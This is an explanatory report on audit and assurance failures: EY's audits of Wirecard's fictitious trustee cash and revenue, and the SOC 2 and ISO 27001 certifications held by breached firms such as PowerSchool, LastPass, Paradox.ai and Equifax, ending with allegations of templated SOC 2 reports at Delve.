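Wirecard's accountants recorded the money in trust from quarterly letters in which the Singapore trustee stated the balance it held for a particular Wirecard subsidiary. The letters did not list payments in or out, so the accountants made a single entry each quarter to bring their books up to the stated balance. The trustee also confirmed its balances to EY. KPMG found no differences between those confirmations and Wirecard's books, but the two were almost certain to match because both sets of figures came from the trustee.

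The evidence for the revenue was similar. The partners e-mailed quarterly statements of the payments they had processed, Wirecard recorded revenue from those statements, and the partners then confirmed to EY what they owed Wirecard.

| Evidence | Who wrote it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly statements of payments processed | The partner | What the partner claimed to have processed |
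| Confirmation of the debt to Wirecard | The partner, to EY | That the partner's figure matched Wirecard's |
| Confirmation of the cash in trust | The trustee, to EY | That the trustee's figure matched Wirecard's |
| Statements from the Singapore bank, 2016–2018 | KPMG received none | Whether the account existed, what it held and who had paid in |

For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary. The only evidence that the partners had paid another €1 billion or so to the trustee was the trustee's letters.

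A reply from the Singapore bank would have shown whether the trustee had such an account and how much it held. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has still found no trace of the missing money, dpa-AFX reported in November 2026. So a truthful reply would almost certainly have shown either no account or a balance far below the one in the trustee's letters.

EY may have had difficulty getting that reply, because the trustee would have been the bank's customer and banks do not normally discuss an account without the holder's permission. But EY could have insisted that Wirecard get the trustee's permission. If the trustee had refused, EY would have lacked evidence for a large part of the company's cash and could not properly have given a clean opinion.

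### The move to the Philippines

In the last quarter of 2019, around the time KPMG began its work, the Singapore trustee ended its relationship with Wirecard and stopped answering questions. On that trustee's recommendation, Wirecard moved the trusteeship to a law firm in the Philippines. KPMG asked for evidence that Wirecard had checked the reliability of either trustee, but received none. Wirecard's executive board did not formally appoint the new trustee until 20 February 2020, about three months after the transfer.

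The new trustee supposedly held the money at two Philippine banks. Electronic copies of account statements showed deposits of €1,000 in early December 2019 and much larger ones on 16 December. The statements did not mention Wirecard or show where the money had come from. When KPMG visited one of the banks on 4 March 2020, a branch employee said that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. Written confirmations from both banks, addressed to EY, followed less than two weeks later and named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners.

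KPMG did not accept the bank confirmations because it had only scans, which EY had passed on. It wanted the department at each bank that normally answers such requests to reply to it directly. The explanation given for the delay was the coronavirus pandemic. KPMG also noticed that one bank had confirmed €1,000 less on each account than the account statements showed. Wirecard's side said the bank had left out the trustee's own opening deposit.

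Kurier reported that all the financial documents on the trustee accounts in Asia were forged. By March 2020, EY had confirmations in the names of two banks for money that did not exist. A letter with a bank's name on it is weak evidence unless the auditor knows who at the bank wrote it. The usual safeguard is for the auditor to find the bank's address independently, send the request there, and receive the reply without it passing through the client or the trustee.

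### What KPMG did differently

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019, after the Financial Times had questioned whether some of the company's customers existed. KPMG investigated until 24 April 2020. Like EY, it had Wirecard as its client, but it had a narrow question to answer and did not have to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

KPMG stressed that its work was not an audit and that it sometimes applied stricter standards, such as tracing transactions back to their origin. It had planned to analyse the original card payments from the partners' systems, match them to settlement records, and read the partners' contracts with merchants. It received none of this material for 2016 to 2018. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews with important staff.

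KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the third-party revenue for those years existed and was correct. In hindsight, that conclusion was generous to Wirecard. Even so, in six months of work, KPMG had been unable to verify revenue that EY had accepted in its audits.

Two of the tests show that a false business can pass extensive checks. In the first, KPMG compared the partners' statements with the agreed commission rates. It could do this at least partly for about 75% of the third-party revenue, and for another 12% it could judge only whether the totals were plausible. It found discrepancies of a net €14 million, which Wirecard had failed to claim. The test covered arithmetic and contract terms, so a fictitious payment with the right commission rate would have passed.

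The second test used data from December 2019, by which time Wirecard had moved the third-party business onto its own platform. KPMG received over 200 million transaction records, covering 863 merchant accounts, and compared them with the partners' statements. The totals differed by no more than 0.017%, and KPMG had so far found no reason to seriously doubt that the data was authentic. It still planned to match the statements to cash received and to ask a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions.

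dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge in the criminal trial said the court had found no indication that the third-party business existed. If he is right, someone invented those records or took them from other business. Comparing the records with the partners' statements could not reveal this, because people with an interest in the result supplied both.

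KPMG also examined Wirecard's controls over the third-party revenue. Wirecard staff compared the partners' statements with screenshots, including some from the partners' systems, and tolerated differences of up to 5%. KPMG found no sign that anyone had checked individual transactions. The main record of these checks was the minutes of quarterly meetings with the partners, and Wirecard told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for 2016 and 2017. On 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report, EY supplied minutes for both years. KPMG did not examine whether these late documents were authentic.

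### The Wambach inquiry

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry into the collapse, and the committee appointed Martin Wambach of the audit firm Rödl & Partner to examine EY's work. His team went through 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including its working papers and 40,000 e-mails. Parliament classified his reports, so the findings first reached the public through the press.

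Wambach found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016, according to *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, a 2021 FT article reprinted in The Irish Times. EY had missed signs of fraud risk, had not fully followed professional guidelines, and had relied on executives' oral assurances on key questions.

Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* (2021) adds details from one unnamed person who knew the report. Wambach listed about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. The audit of the 2016 accounts raised some 20 issues, several of which substantially affected the figures. EY signed after Wirecard's board sent late answers, but did not obtain documents to prove them. Much of the evidence came from Wirecard's own oral and written statements to the auditors rather than from neutral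 parties such as banks.

In a 50-page addendum on the 2018 audit, Wambach wrote that EY appeared to have validated the existence and amount of the third-party revenue "only indirectly", through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. The data available at Wirecard were not detailed enough to check individual transactions. EY had not fully audited the payment systems of Senjo and Al Alam, and inconsistencies in the confirmations could have alerted EY. The Irish Times also reports his finding that Wirecard failed to disclose that the third-party revenue had never brought in any cash.

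KPMG and Rödl & Partner both compete with EY for audits, and both examined the evidence after the suspicions became public. But they reached the same view of the main weakness from different sources. KPMG examined Wirecard's records before the collapse, and Wambach of Rödl & Partner examined EY's files afterwards.

### The warnings

Many people outside Wirecard had doubted its accounts for years. In February 2016 a group of short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) published accusations of fraud and money laundering under the name Zatarra Research. They stood to profit if people believed them, which made it easy for Wirecard to dismiss them.

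The FT's reporting was harder to dismiss because it was based on internal documents. From 30 January 2019, the newspaper published allegations of inflated revenue and backdated contracts at Wirecard's Singapore offices. In May 2019 it quoted a whistleblower who said revenue recorded at Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary did not seem to match any cash flows and had never passed through the subsidiary's bank accounts. An auditor could have checked that claim against bank records.

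That October the FT contacted 34 companies that appeared in Wirecard's internal reports as customers of the Dubai partner. Eight had closed by the time the reports credited them with business in 2017, and 15 had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of hundreds of merchants. KPMG asked for the merchants' names, but Wirecard could not supply them. For 2019 Wirecard supplied a list of 33 companies, and the investigators found 32 of them in company registers, which showed that the companies existed but not that they had any business with Wirecard.

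EY carried out what it called "extended audit procedures" on the Singapore allegations as part of its 2018 audit, and then gave a clean opinion on the accounts.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, first acted against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two FT reporters. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

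The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how German regulators had supervised Wirecard's financial reporting. At the time, a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined listed companies' accounts first, and BaFin could step in later. The review found that FREP had missed signals in the international media and had not selected Wirecard's reports for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination. BaFin had not asked it to. Both bodies selected the company's accounts from 2018 onwards, but they did not examine the third-party business until October 2019, although serious allegations about it had appeared early that year.

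According to ESMA, both regulators, BaFin and FREP, had enough skilled staff. Their problems lay more in how they shared responsibility and information. They disagreed about who should deal with suspected fraud, and confidentiality rules sometimes kept them from exchanging information. BaFin's accounting enforcement team was unaware of relevant articles, even when Wirecard's share price dropped sharply after publication.

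Some staff in BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not know which shares its employees held. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail on Wirecard. ESMA saw a heightened risk that the ministry could influence BaFin but found no concrete evidence that it had. The reviewers said they had tried to disregard what the collapse had revealed, although nobody can do that completely.

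### EY's defence

EY says an elaborate fraud deceived it and that its German auditors worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith". It told the Financial Times it could not comment on Wambach's addendum because it had not received a copy.

The fraud was certainly elaborate. The Munich court has shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and has largely confirmed the prosecution's case, called the company's figures "synthetic fictions", dpa-AFX reports. Even with the powers of a criminal court, the judges struggled to get evidence from abroad because dozens of foreign witnesses could not be found, refused to testify or did not respond. KPMG's investigators, who already had reason to be suspicious, received data that looked right and heard a bank employee vouch for the money.

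This defence is strongest for the confirmations of March 2020, when EY at least had documents in the banks' names. Those confirmations were for the 2019 accounts, which EY refused to certify that summer, so it never gave an opinion on them.

The defence that forgery deceived EY is much weaker for the earlier audits. Forgery does not explain why EY accepted oral assurances in place of documents, or why it closed about 20 issues on the 2016 accounts without written proof. The trustee's letters may well have been false, but they plainly contained a single balance and came from the trustee rather than a bank. The fraudsters might have intercepted a request to the Singapore bank or had help inside it, but according to Wambach, EY relied on the partners and the trustee to confirm the 2018 revenue.

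EY could also argue that auditors are not forensic investigators, and that KPMG claimed to apply stricter standards than an audit requires. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that EY did not trace millions of card payments, but it does not excuse accepting a trustee's letter as evidence of a large part of a client's cash, especially after the FT had published a whistleblower's doubts about that cash.

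### The regulator's sanctions

On 31 March 2023 the Auditor Oversight Body, which regulates auditors in Germany, found breaches of professional duties in the audits of Wirecard and Wirecard Bank for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, a category that includes listed companies and banks. The firm could keep its existing clients. The regulator also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. Seven others had given up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them.

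German law prevents the Auditor Oversight Body from naming those it disciplines, but EY audited Wirecard. The case was the largest in the regulator's history, and the decision was open to appeal. After examining the working papers and hearing those concerned, the regulator independently confirmed that the audits had not met the profession's rules. It did not specify in its announcement which duties the auditors breached, so it is unclear from the announcement how much the missing bank evidence weighed in the decision.

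### What investors can still claim from EY

Investors' civil claims came to as much as €8.5 billion, 17,000 times the regulator's fine. About 8,700 investors had sued by February 2025, and another 19,000 had registered claims without suing, according to tagesschau's *Dämpfer für Zehntausende Wirecard-Kläger*. EY was the main target because it was solvent, while Wirecard and its former chief executive, Markus Braun, had little money left.

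Wirecard's shareholders can expect nothing from its insolvency estate. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that deceived shareholders rank behind ordinary creditors. Haufe's *Wirecard* reports that the estate held about €650 million, far less than the ordinary creditors' claims.

German law lets courts settle questions common to many investors' suits in a single model case. In February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Court held that the claims against EY did not belong in the model case on Wirecard. Model cases cover only claims about false information given to the capital market, and the court reasoned that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the false accounts along with EY's opinions on them.

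More than a thousand investors appealed. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected all the appeals, as dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* reports. The ruling concerned the procedure and did not clear EY of wrongdoing. Investors can still sue EY individually for allegedly breaching its duties as auditor.

Those suits will be hard to win. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a press release by lawyers for the claimants, acknowledges that the court indicated EY is liable only if it caused harm intentionally and in a way that offends against good morals. A finding that EY breached its professional duties would therefore not be enough by itself to entitle an investor to damages. The lawyers call the evidence overwhelming and believe it meets this threshold. They also welcomed the ruling because courts in Munich can now resume individual suits that had been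 on hold. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to file suits of their own. According to BR's *Wirecard-Musterverfahren*, EY has denied that investors have any claims for damages against it, whether they sue together or separately.

Evidence of what EY's auditors knew may come from another case. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY in December 2025 to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator comprehensive information and access to its files. The order favours the administrator rather than the shareholders, but the files concern the same audits.

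### The criminal trial

Braun, Bellenhaus and Wirecard's former chief accountant have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. All sides accept that there was fraud in the billions and dispute only who committed it. Prosecutors say that Braun and accomplices invented the third-party revenue. Braun says that the business was real and that others, led by the fugitive former board member Jan Marsalek, diverted its profits without his knowledge. The judges have repeatedly indicated they do not believe him, although no document has yet proved his involvement beyond doubt. The former chief accountant also denies taking part.

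EY is not a defendant, but the dispute matters for judging its audits. On Braun's account, there were real payments that an auditor could have traced to their destination, while on the prosecution's account there were no such payments. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, although dpa warns that further delays are possible.

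## Data breaches at certified firms

The missing cash showed that Wirecard's accounts were false, but a data breach does not by itself show that a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate was wrong. To judge the auditor, we have to know where the failed control stood in the audit. There are four possibilities:

- The control was outside the audit's scope.
- The control was in scope, but the auditor's sample did not include the faulty instance.
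- The auditor examined the control and recorded it as working.
- The criteria did not require the control.

Comparing a breach with an earlier audit requires a dated report or certificate. PowerSchool and LastPass are the best-documented cases, because each had one shortly before its breach and a regulator investigated afterwards. Paradox.ai passed its audits six years before outsiders got into its system, but the account they used already existed around the time of the audits. Equifax had a certificate that its certifier later suspended, though the certificate's date and scope are less certain. The well-known 2023 breaches at Okta and Capita cannot be used to identify what an auditor missed without a dated report or certificate to compare them with.

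### PowerSchool and the support portal

PowerSchool sells schools a Student Information System (SIS) that holds pupils' records, which can include home addresses, medical notes and custody arrangements. On 28 December 2024 the company discovered that an intruder had been copying data from the SIS since 19 December. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) counts more than 700,000 people affected in that province. It also cites news reports that the breach affected at least 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers worldwide.

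The intruder logged in to PowerSource with the username and password of a contractor who did support work for PowerSchool. Schools use this website to request help, and support staff can use it to connect to a school's student information system (SIS). PowerSource did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. The same username and password then gave the intruder access to the SIS of any school that had remote maintenance switched on.

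PowerSchool had a SOC 2 Type II report on security, availability and confidentiality for 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024. The report covered the SIS and six other products, but not PowerSource. The company had also hired outsiders to look for weaknesses by attacking its systems, but this penetration test, which ended on 25 June 2024, left out PowerSource too. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta concluded that neither assessment could have identified the missing login factor, the reuse of one password for both systems, or the open maintenance setting.

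That goes slightly too far for the maintenance setting, which was part of the SIS that both assessments covered. An auditor who asked how support staff reached a school's data would soon have learned about PowerSource. The commissioner pointed out that it is up to the company to choose the scope of such an assessment, since it knows its own systems best. PowerSchool's scope followed its list of products, but the intruder reached one of those products through a support tool that schools don't buy separately.

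The ISO 27001 certificate is harder to explain because PowerSchool told the commissioner that the certifier, A-LIGN, had included the PowerSource portal in its recertification audit of March 2024, nine months before the breach. The standard's annex lists controls on privileged access, remote working and secure authentication. If PowerSchool's statement is right, A-LIGN had the portal in scope and found nothing serious enough to withhold the certificate.

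A-LIGN may have tested other aspects of PowerSource, or accepted a risk assessment in which a password was good enough. The ISO control on authentication leaves the choice of technology to the company's policy. The commissioner, however, applied a stricter standard and found that a password alone fell below industry standards for a system on the open internet that gave access to such sensitive records. That finding concerned PowerSchool's duties to the schools, and the commissioner did not judge A-LIGN's work. Still, a customer would expect an audit of a support portal to establish how people log in.

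### A control left to the schools

PowerSchool and the schools disagree about the maintenance setting. PowerSchool says the setting was on by default only for the first 30 days after installation, then switched off unless the school turned it back on. The company says it advised schools to keep the setting off when they did not need support.

Four Alberta school bodies that ran their own installations gave different accounts of the feature. One described a switch with no time limit, and another understood that it had been on by default. A third had not known the feature existed, and its staff had never used it to get help.

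The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta sided with the schools and called PowerSchool's version highly unlikely. The commissioner treated the setting being on at every affected school as a sign that it was the default. That is weak evidence, because the intruder could only get into schools where the setting was on. The share of all PowerSchool's customers with it on would be much better evidence. The strongest support for the commissioner's finding is the testimony of the schools that had never heard of the setting. The number of affected schools also gives some support, since it is hard to believe that so many administrators had each turned the setting on and forgotten about it.

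The dispute matters for the SOC 2 report because, by PowerSchool's account, keeping maintenance access off was a complementary user entity control, meaning that the customer was responsible for it. A clean opinion that relied on this control would have applied only to schools that kept the access off. A school that had never heard of the setting could not do so, and the auditor's tests at PowerSchool would not have revealed that the school was unaware of it.

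The commissioner added that even PowerSchool's version fell short, because a company should leave such a feature off until someone needs it. Remote maintenance also endangered schools that had chosen to keep their records on their own servers.

### Tests that PowerSchool could have passed

Some of PowerSchool's weaknesses were in its rules, and an auditor who checks only whether staff follow the rules will not find those. The company's password policy required at least eight characters, and the stolen password had ten. The US standards institute NIST, whose guidelines PowerSchool said it followed, asks for at least 15 characters when a password is the only login factor.

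PowerSchool's access policy barred system administrators from logging in from outside with their privileged accounts. In a draft report, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta concluded that the company had broken this rule. PowerSchool replied that the contractor was a support engineer with maintenance access, not a system administrator. The commissioner accepted the correction and instead found the policy deficient because it did not mention maintenance access. An auditor could have tested compliance with that policy every year and found no exceptions.

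The SOC 2 report also covered a limited period, which ended less than seven weeks before someone used the contractor's login on 16 August 2024. CrowdStrike, the security firm that investigated the breach for PowerSchool, could not tell whether this was the same intruder. The SIS logs did not go back far enough to show whether anyone had taken data in August or September.

One other failure probably did fall within the SOC 2 report's scope. An Alberta school division stopped using the SIS in 2021. In July 2022 it noticed its site was still live and asked PowerSchool to take it down and purge the data. PowerSchool replied within two weeks that the decommissioning was complete. In January 2025 the division's staff found they could still log in, and records of the division's former pupils were involved in the breach. Prairie Spirit School Division in Saskatchewan, which had also left PowerSchool,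 discovered in January 2024 that its site was still running.

The AICPA's criteria for confidentiality include disposing of confidential information. PowerSchool's report covered confidentiality and the student information system (SIS), and both sites were live throughout the audit period. It is unclear whether the auditor tested any closed accounts. Even if it did, its sample could easily have missed these two.

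### One account in 2,000

Suppose a company has 2,000 user accounts and one of them lacks a second login factor. An auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has a 1.25% chance of picking it. If she draws a fresh sample every year for ten years, her chance of ever finding it is still only about 12%. To be 95% sure of finding it in a single audit, she would have to check 1,900 accounts. An attacker with stolen passwords can use a program to try all 2,000 accounts and needs to get into only one.

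Checking every account is better than drawing a larger sample. Most login systems can export a list of every account with its settings, and an auditor can filter that list for accounts without a second factor in a few minutes. This check works only if the list is complete. Sampling still makes sense for approvals and other human decisions, because somebody has to read them one at a time.

Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the PowerSource case, because the whole portal seems to have lacked two-factor authentication. An auditor would have seen this by checking a single account or watching someone log in.

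Paradox.ai supplies McHire, a website where a chatbot screens people who apply for jobs at McDonald's. In 2025 two security researchers noticed a small link on its login page for "Paradox team members" and got in by entering 123456 as both username and password, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account of the discovery on ian.sh. The site also had the flaw named in the title, a common programming error that lets a logged-in user open other people's records by changing a number in a request. Together the password and the flaw exposed 64 million job applications, though that figure doesn't measure how many people had their data taken.

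KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site on computer crime, reports that Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had completed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II audits. The company said the account was a test account, unused from 2019 until the researchers found it, and that its yearly penetration tests had missed it. When asked how it had passed the audits with such practices, Paradox.ai said that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to the same security standards.

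The 2019 announcement shows that Paradox.ai passed two audits around the time somebody was using an account with the password 123456, one of the most common in the world. It doesn't show which certificates the company held in 2025. A sample of 25 accounts could easily have missed that account, especially if nobody had put test accounts on the list. But even basic password rules would block 123456, and an auditor could have checked for such rules by trying to set that password, whichever accounts were in her sample.

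A security specialist told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 both already outline the processes that were missing at McHire. One of these was a regular review of access rights, which would have flagged a powerful account that nobody used.

### LastPass and the engineer's home computer

LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted "vaults", announced on 27 July 2022 that it had obtained an ISO 27001 certificate, according to the trade publication Security Informed (2022). Fifteen days later, an alert revealed an intruder in its systems.

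According to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the intruder first got into a developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code. These included an encrypted key to LastPass's backups. To use it, the intruder also needed one key to decrypt it and another to open the storage. Only four senior engineers had the decryption key, and they kept it in their own LastPass work vaults.

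On 12 August the intruder broke into the home computer of one of these engineers through a media-streaming program with a known vulnerability. They installed software that recorded his typing and captured his master password. They got past the second login factor with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted. LastPass let staff link their private and work vaults under one master password, so the password opened both. LastPass replaced the storage keys between 16 and 18 August, but the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's work vault on 20 August.

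By 22 September the intruder had copied a backup with data on 1,631,410 UK customers, including the encrypted vault contents of about 1.2 million of them. The regulator found no evidence that the intruder had decrypted the passwords. It fined LastPass £1,228,283 for letting staff with access to sensitive keys open their work vaults on personal devices and link their work and personal vaults.

LastPass's July 2022 certificate was for the 2013 edition of ISO 27001. ISO did not publish the 2022 edition until October of that year, when the copying was over. The ICO notes that LastPass held accreditation to the 2022 edition during the period of the infringements, which ran from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024. Assured (2026), a security magazine, wrongly takes this to mean that LastPass held it at the time of the breach. The difference matters less than it might seem, because the 2013 edition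 also had controls on mobile devices and on working from home.

Neither edition bans staff from using their own computers, and both let the company set the rules. LastPass staff could reach the internal network only from a company laptop, over a secure connection and with a second login factor. To get work email on their phones, they had to register the phones with software that could erase company data remotely. A certifier who tested these rules could well have found that everyone obeyed them. The rules did not help because the work vaults were on the open internet, where an engineer could open them from any computer.

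Of these cases, the LastPass breach comes closest to a failure of a control that the criteria did not require, but the certifier is not entirely blameless. ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its risks, and for a firm that keeps other people's passwords, the most obvious risk is losing the keys to its own backups. Only four people had those keys, and a certifier who read LastPass's risk assessment could have asked who they were and on which devices they used the keys.

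The regulator accepted that the attack would still have been possible if personal devices had been banned. The first laptop the intruder entered was a developer's company machine.

LastPass also failed to act on a warning. On 15 October 2022, Amazon's monitoring service for the backup storage raised an alert. LastPass's security centre sent it to a mailing list that included only one LastPass employee. The others worked for GoTo, a sister business from which LastPass was separating. Neither side was sure who should investigate, and LastPass's security team did not hear of the alert until 2 November. The copying had already ended, so the confusion delayed the warning to customers but did not cause the theft. ISO 27001 covers incident handling, but a certifier who read the written procedure in July would have had no reason to object to it. Sending a test alert to see who replied might have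 revealed the problem.

### Equifax and EY CertifyPoint

Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, announced on 7 September 2017 that an attacker had accessed the personal information of more than 143 million people. About 19,000 of them were Canadians, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019), and the attacker obtained almost all of these Canadians' social insurance numbers.

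The attackers exploited a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a widely used component for building websites. Equifax's technology staff learned of it on 9 March 2017 and had instructions to install the fix within 48 hours. In October, the former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that they had not done so.

Equifax's ISO certificate came from EY CertifyPoint, a subsidiary of EY, and EY also audited Equifax's accounts. The article *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, from BIIA, an association of business information companies, says EY CertifyPoint had audited and certified the quality of Equifax's software update processes. If so, the certifier had examined and approved the control that failed.

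Equifax's own audit in 2015 found more than 8,500 vulnerabilities with overdue fixes. It also found that the company had no complete inventory of its computers and relied on an "honor system" for installing fixes. Equifax did no follow-up audit. The company's size was part of the difficulty. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) describes a string of acquisitions, beginning in 2005, that made the company's systems more complex and harder to secure.

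ISO 27001 requires a company to run internal audits and act on the results, and certifiers normally ask to see those audits. A certifier who read the 2015 audit would have had good reason to check whether the company had cleared the backlog. If EY CertifyPoint never saw that audit, we would want to know why.

The case against the certifier depends on what the certificate covered. A certifier can only suspend a certificate that is still valid, so Equifax very probably held this one when the attackers got in. But it may have covered only some of the company's services or data centres, which could have left out the unpatched system. Customers would have had trouble finding out what it covered. A brochure for one of the company's services (Equifax, 2021) lists "ISO 27001-global certification" in the same sentence as SOC 2 reports and a certificate for card payments, as part of a "multitude of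 security credentials".

According to BIIA, financial auditors rely on ISO certifications when they assess the systems behind a company's accounts. EY could therefore have relied on the work of its own subsidiary, EY CertifyPoint, when it audited Equifax. That would be close to self-review, although EY CertifyPoint certified the systems but did not design them.

### The certifiers' defence

Certifiers and auditors can correctly reply that they never promised there would be no breach. A determined attacker can get past good defences.

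Certifiers can also argue that a breach does not prove the audit was wrong. Suppose that 1,000 companies hold certificates, and that 200 of them have serious weaknesses that the certifier missed. In a given year, intruders break into 10% of the weak companies and 2% of the sound ones, which makes 20 breaches at weak companies and 16 at sound ones. After a breach, the chance that the company was weak rises from 20% to 56%, so it is reasonable to suspect the certifier. But 16 of the 36 breached companies had no serious weakness for the certifier to find. These figures are invented, and different ones would give different probabilities, but as long as some sound companies are breached, some certifiers will be blamed even though they missed no serious weakness.

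How well the defence works depends on the control:

| Failed control | Where it stood in the audit | Does the defence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Second login factor on PowerSchool's support portal | Outside the SOC 2 report, but inside the ISO audit if PowerSchool is right | Mostly for the SOC 2 auditor; doubtful for the ISO certifier |
| Deletion of former customers' records at PowerSchool | Probably inside the SOC 2 report; sampling unclear | Yes, if the auditor tested closed accounts and drew others |
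| Closing unused accounts at Paradox.ai | Covered by the criteria; probably not in the sample | Yes for the single account, less so for the weak password |
| Keeping backup keys off home computers at LastPass | ISO 27001 leaves this to the company | Mostly, unless the risk assessment ignored the keys |
| Urgent software fixes at Equifax | EY CertifyPoint certified the process, according to BIIA | No, if the certificate covered the affected system |

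The defence is strongest for LastPass, where an intruder combined a company laptop, a home computer, a streaming program and a stolen cookie. No standard would have led a certifier to test for that exact sequence. The defence is weakest where the certifier had a listed control to check. Equifax had long failed to install fixes, as its own files recorded, and PowerSchool's PowerSource login page was publicly visible. Even in these two cases the evidence is not conclusive, because a regulator examined PowerSchool but not its certifier, and the claim about Equifax's certificate comes from a secondary source.

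If the control that failed was out of scope, the auditor is technically not at fault, but that doesn't help the customer much. The company chose the scope and then advertised the result. Since the breach, PowerSchool has told schools that it is continuing its ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits to "validate our rigorous and ongoing commitment to cybersecurity". An audit with the same scope as the last SOC 2 report would still omit the portal that the intruder used.

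Support systems may be a common gap. Okta, which runs login services for other companies, lost data in a similar way in 2023. Okta's account, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), reports that an intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers in the company's support system. Some of those files contained tokens that could let the intruder take over a customer's session without a password. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* later added that the intruder had downloaded a report with names and email addresses of support users. Okta's main product may have been secure against direct attack, as PowerSchool's SIS may have been. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but a customer reading a SOC 2 report could reasonably check first whether it covers the support tools.

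Finding a weakness also does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. At Capita, a British outsourcing company, penetration testers had repeatedly reported that administrators' accounts were poorly protected in the months before the 2023 attack, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Capita did not correct the problem or share the warning across the group. The intruder took over one of these accounts and used it to move through eight parts of the network. An auditor checking a sample could not have learned more than the testers had already told Capita, but an auditor who read their reports could have refused a clean opinion until Capita acted on them.

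Certifiers sometimes blame customers for reading too much into a certificate, but regulators have been more sympathetic. The ICO held that LastPass's customers had a right to expect it to adhere rigorously to the accreditations it "prominently publicised on its website". Bridewell, a security consultancy, told Assured that a buyer's usual checks cover encryption, certificates and how often a company runs penetration tests, and that LastPass passed them all. A more careful buyer would probably also have approved LastPass.

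PowerSchool's contracts with Alberta schools promised independent audits and offered information on its ISO certificate and SOC 2 reports to schools that first signed an agreement. Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner thought it reasonable for the schools to have relied on the security measures in those contracts. It still found that all 33 school bodies had failed to protect their pupils' data, partly because they had no adequate procedures for checking on their suppliers and partly because the law made them answerable for PowerSchool's failures.

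## Allegations of fabricated SOC 2 reports at Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of customers of Delve, an American start-up that sells automated compliance, held SOC 2 reports for which nobody had done a real audit. The accusation is more basic than the doubts about PowerSchool's auditors and LastPass's certifiers, who did examine something but may not have examined the right things.

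Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. The company went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* gives Delve's valuation as $300 million. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, it has more than 1,700 customers. Its software gathers the policies, settings and training records that an auditor wants to see. Delve is not an accounting firm, so a licensed accountant still has to test the controls and sign the report.

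The accuser claims to work for a former customer. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) describes a sales call on which the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once the company mentioned a competitor, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. The platform then offered ready-made policies, ten standard risks and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, and the company accepted them all. This took about four hours, plus two hours per employee, compared with more than 200 hours when the company later did the same work properly. Delve's standard Type II report stated that the auditor had found no exceptions in the company's board meetings or its daily backups, although the company had neither.

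DeepDelver admits that the company knew its policies were untrue when it adopted them. This admission makes the account slightly more credible, because people rarely invent stories that make them look bad, but an anonymous author risks little by making it.

### The leaked drafts

In December 2025 an anonymous e-mail told Delve's customers that a publicly accessible company spreadsheet linked to their confidential reports. Kaushik wrote to customers that the e-mail's claims about the audits were false and that their reports were still valid, but he confirmed that "human error" had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. Someone had already copied the files, and DeepDelver published them, so others can repeat the analysis.

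The set contains 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 are Type II. The best-known finding from the analysis is that 493 of the 494 reports contain the same sentence about device-scanning software. This figure does not measure how similar the reports are overall. The sentence comes from the system description, which the audited company is supposed to write and may base on a template, so the count alone shows only that nearly all the companies used the same template.

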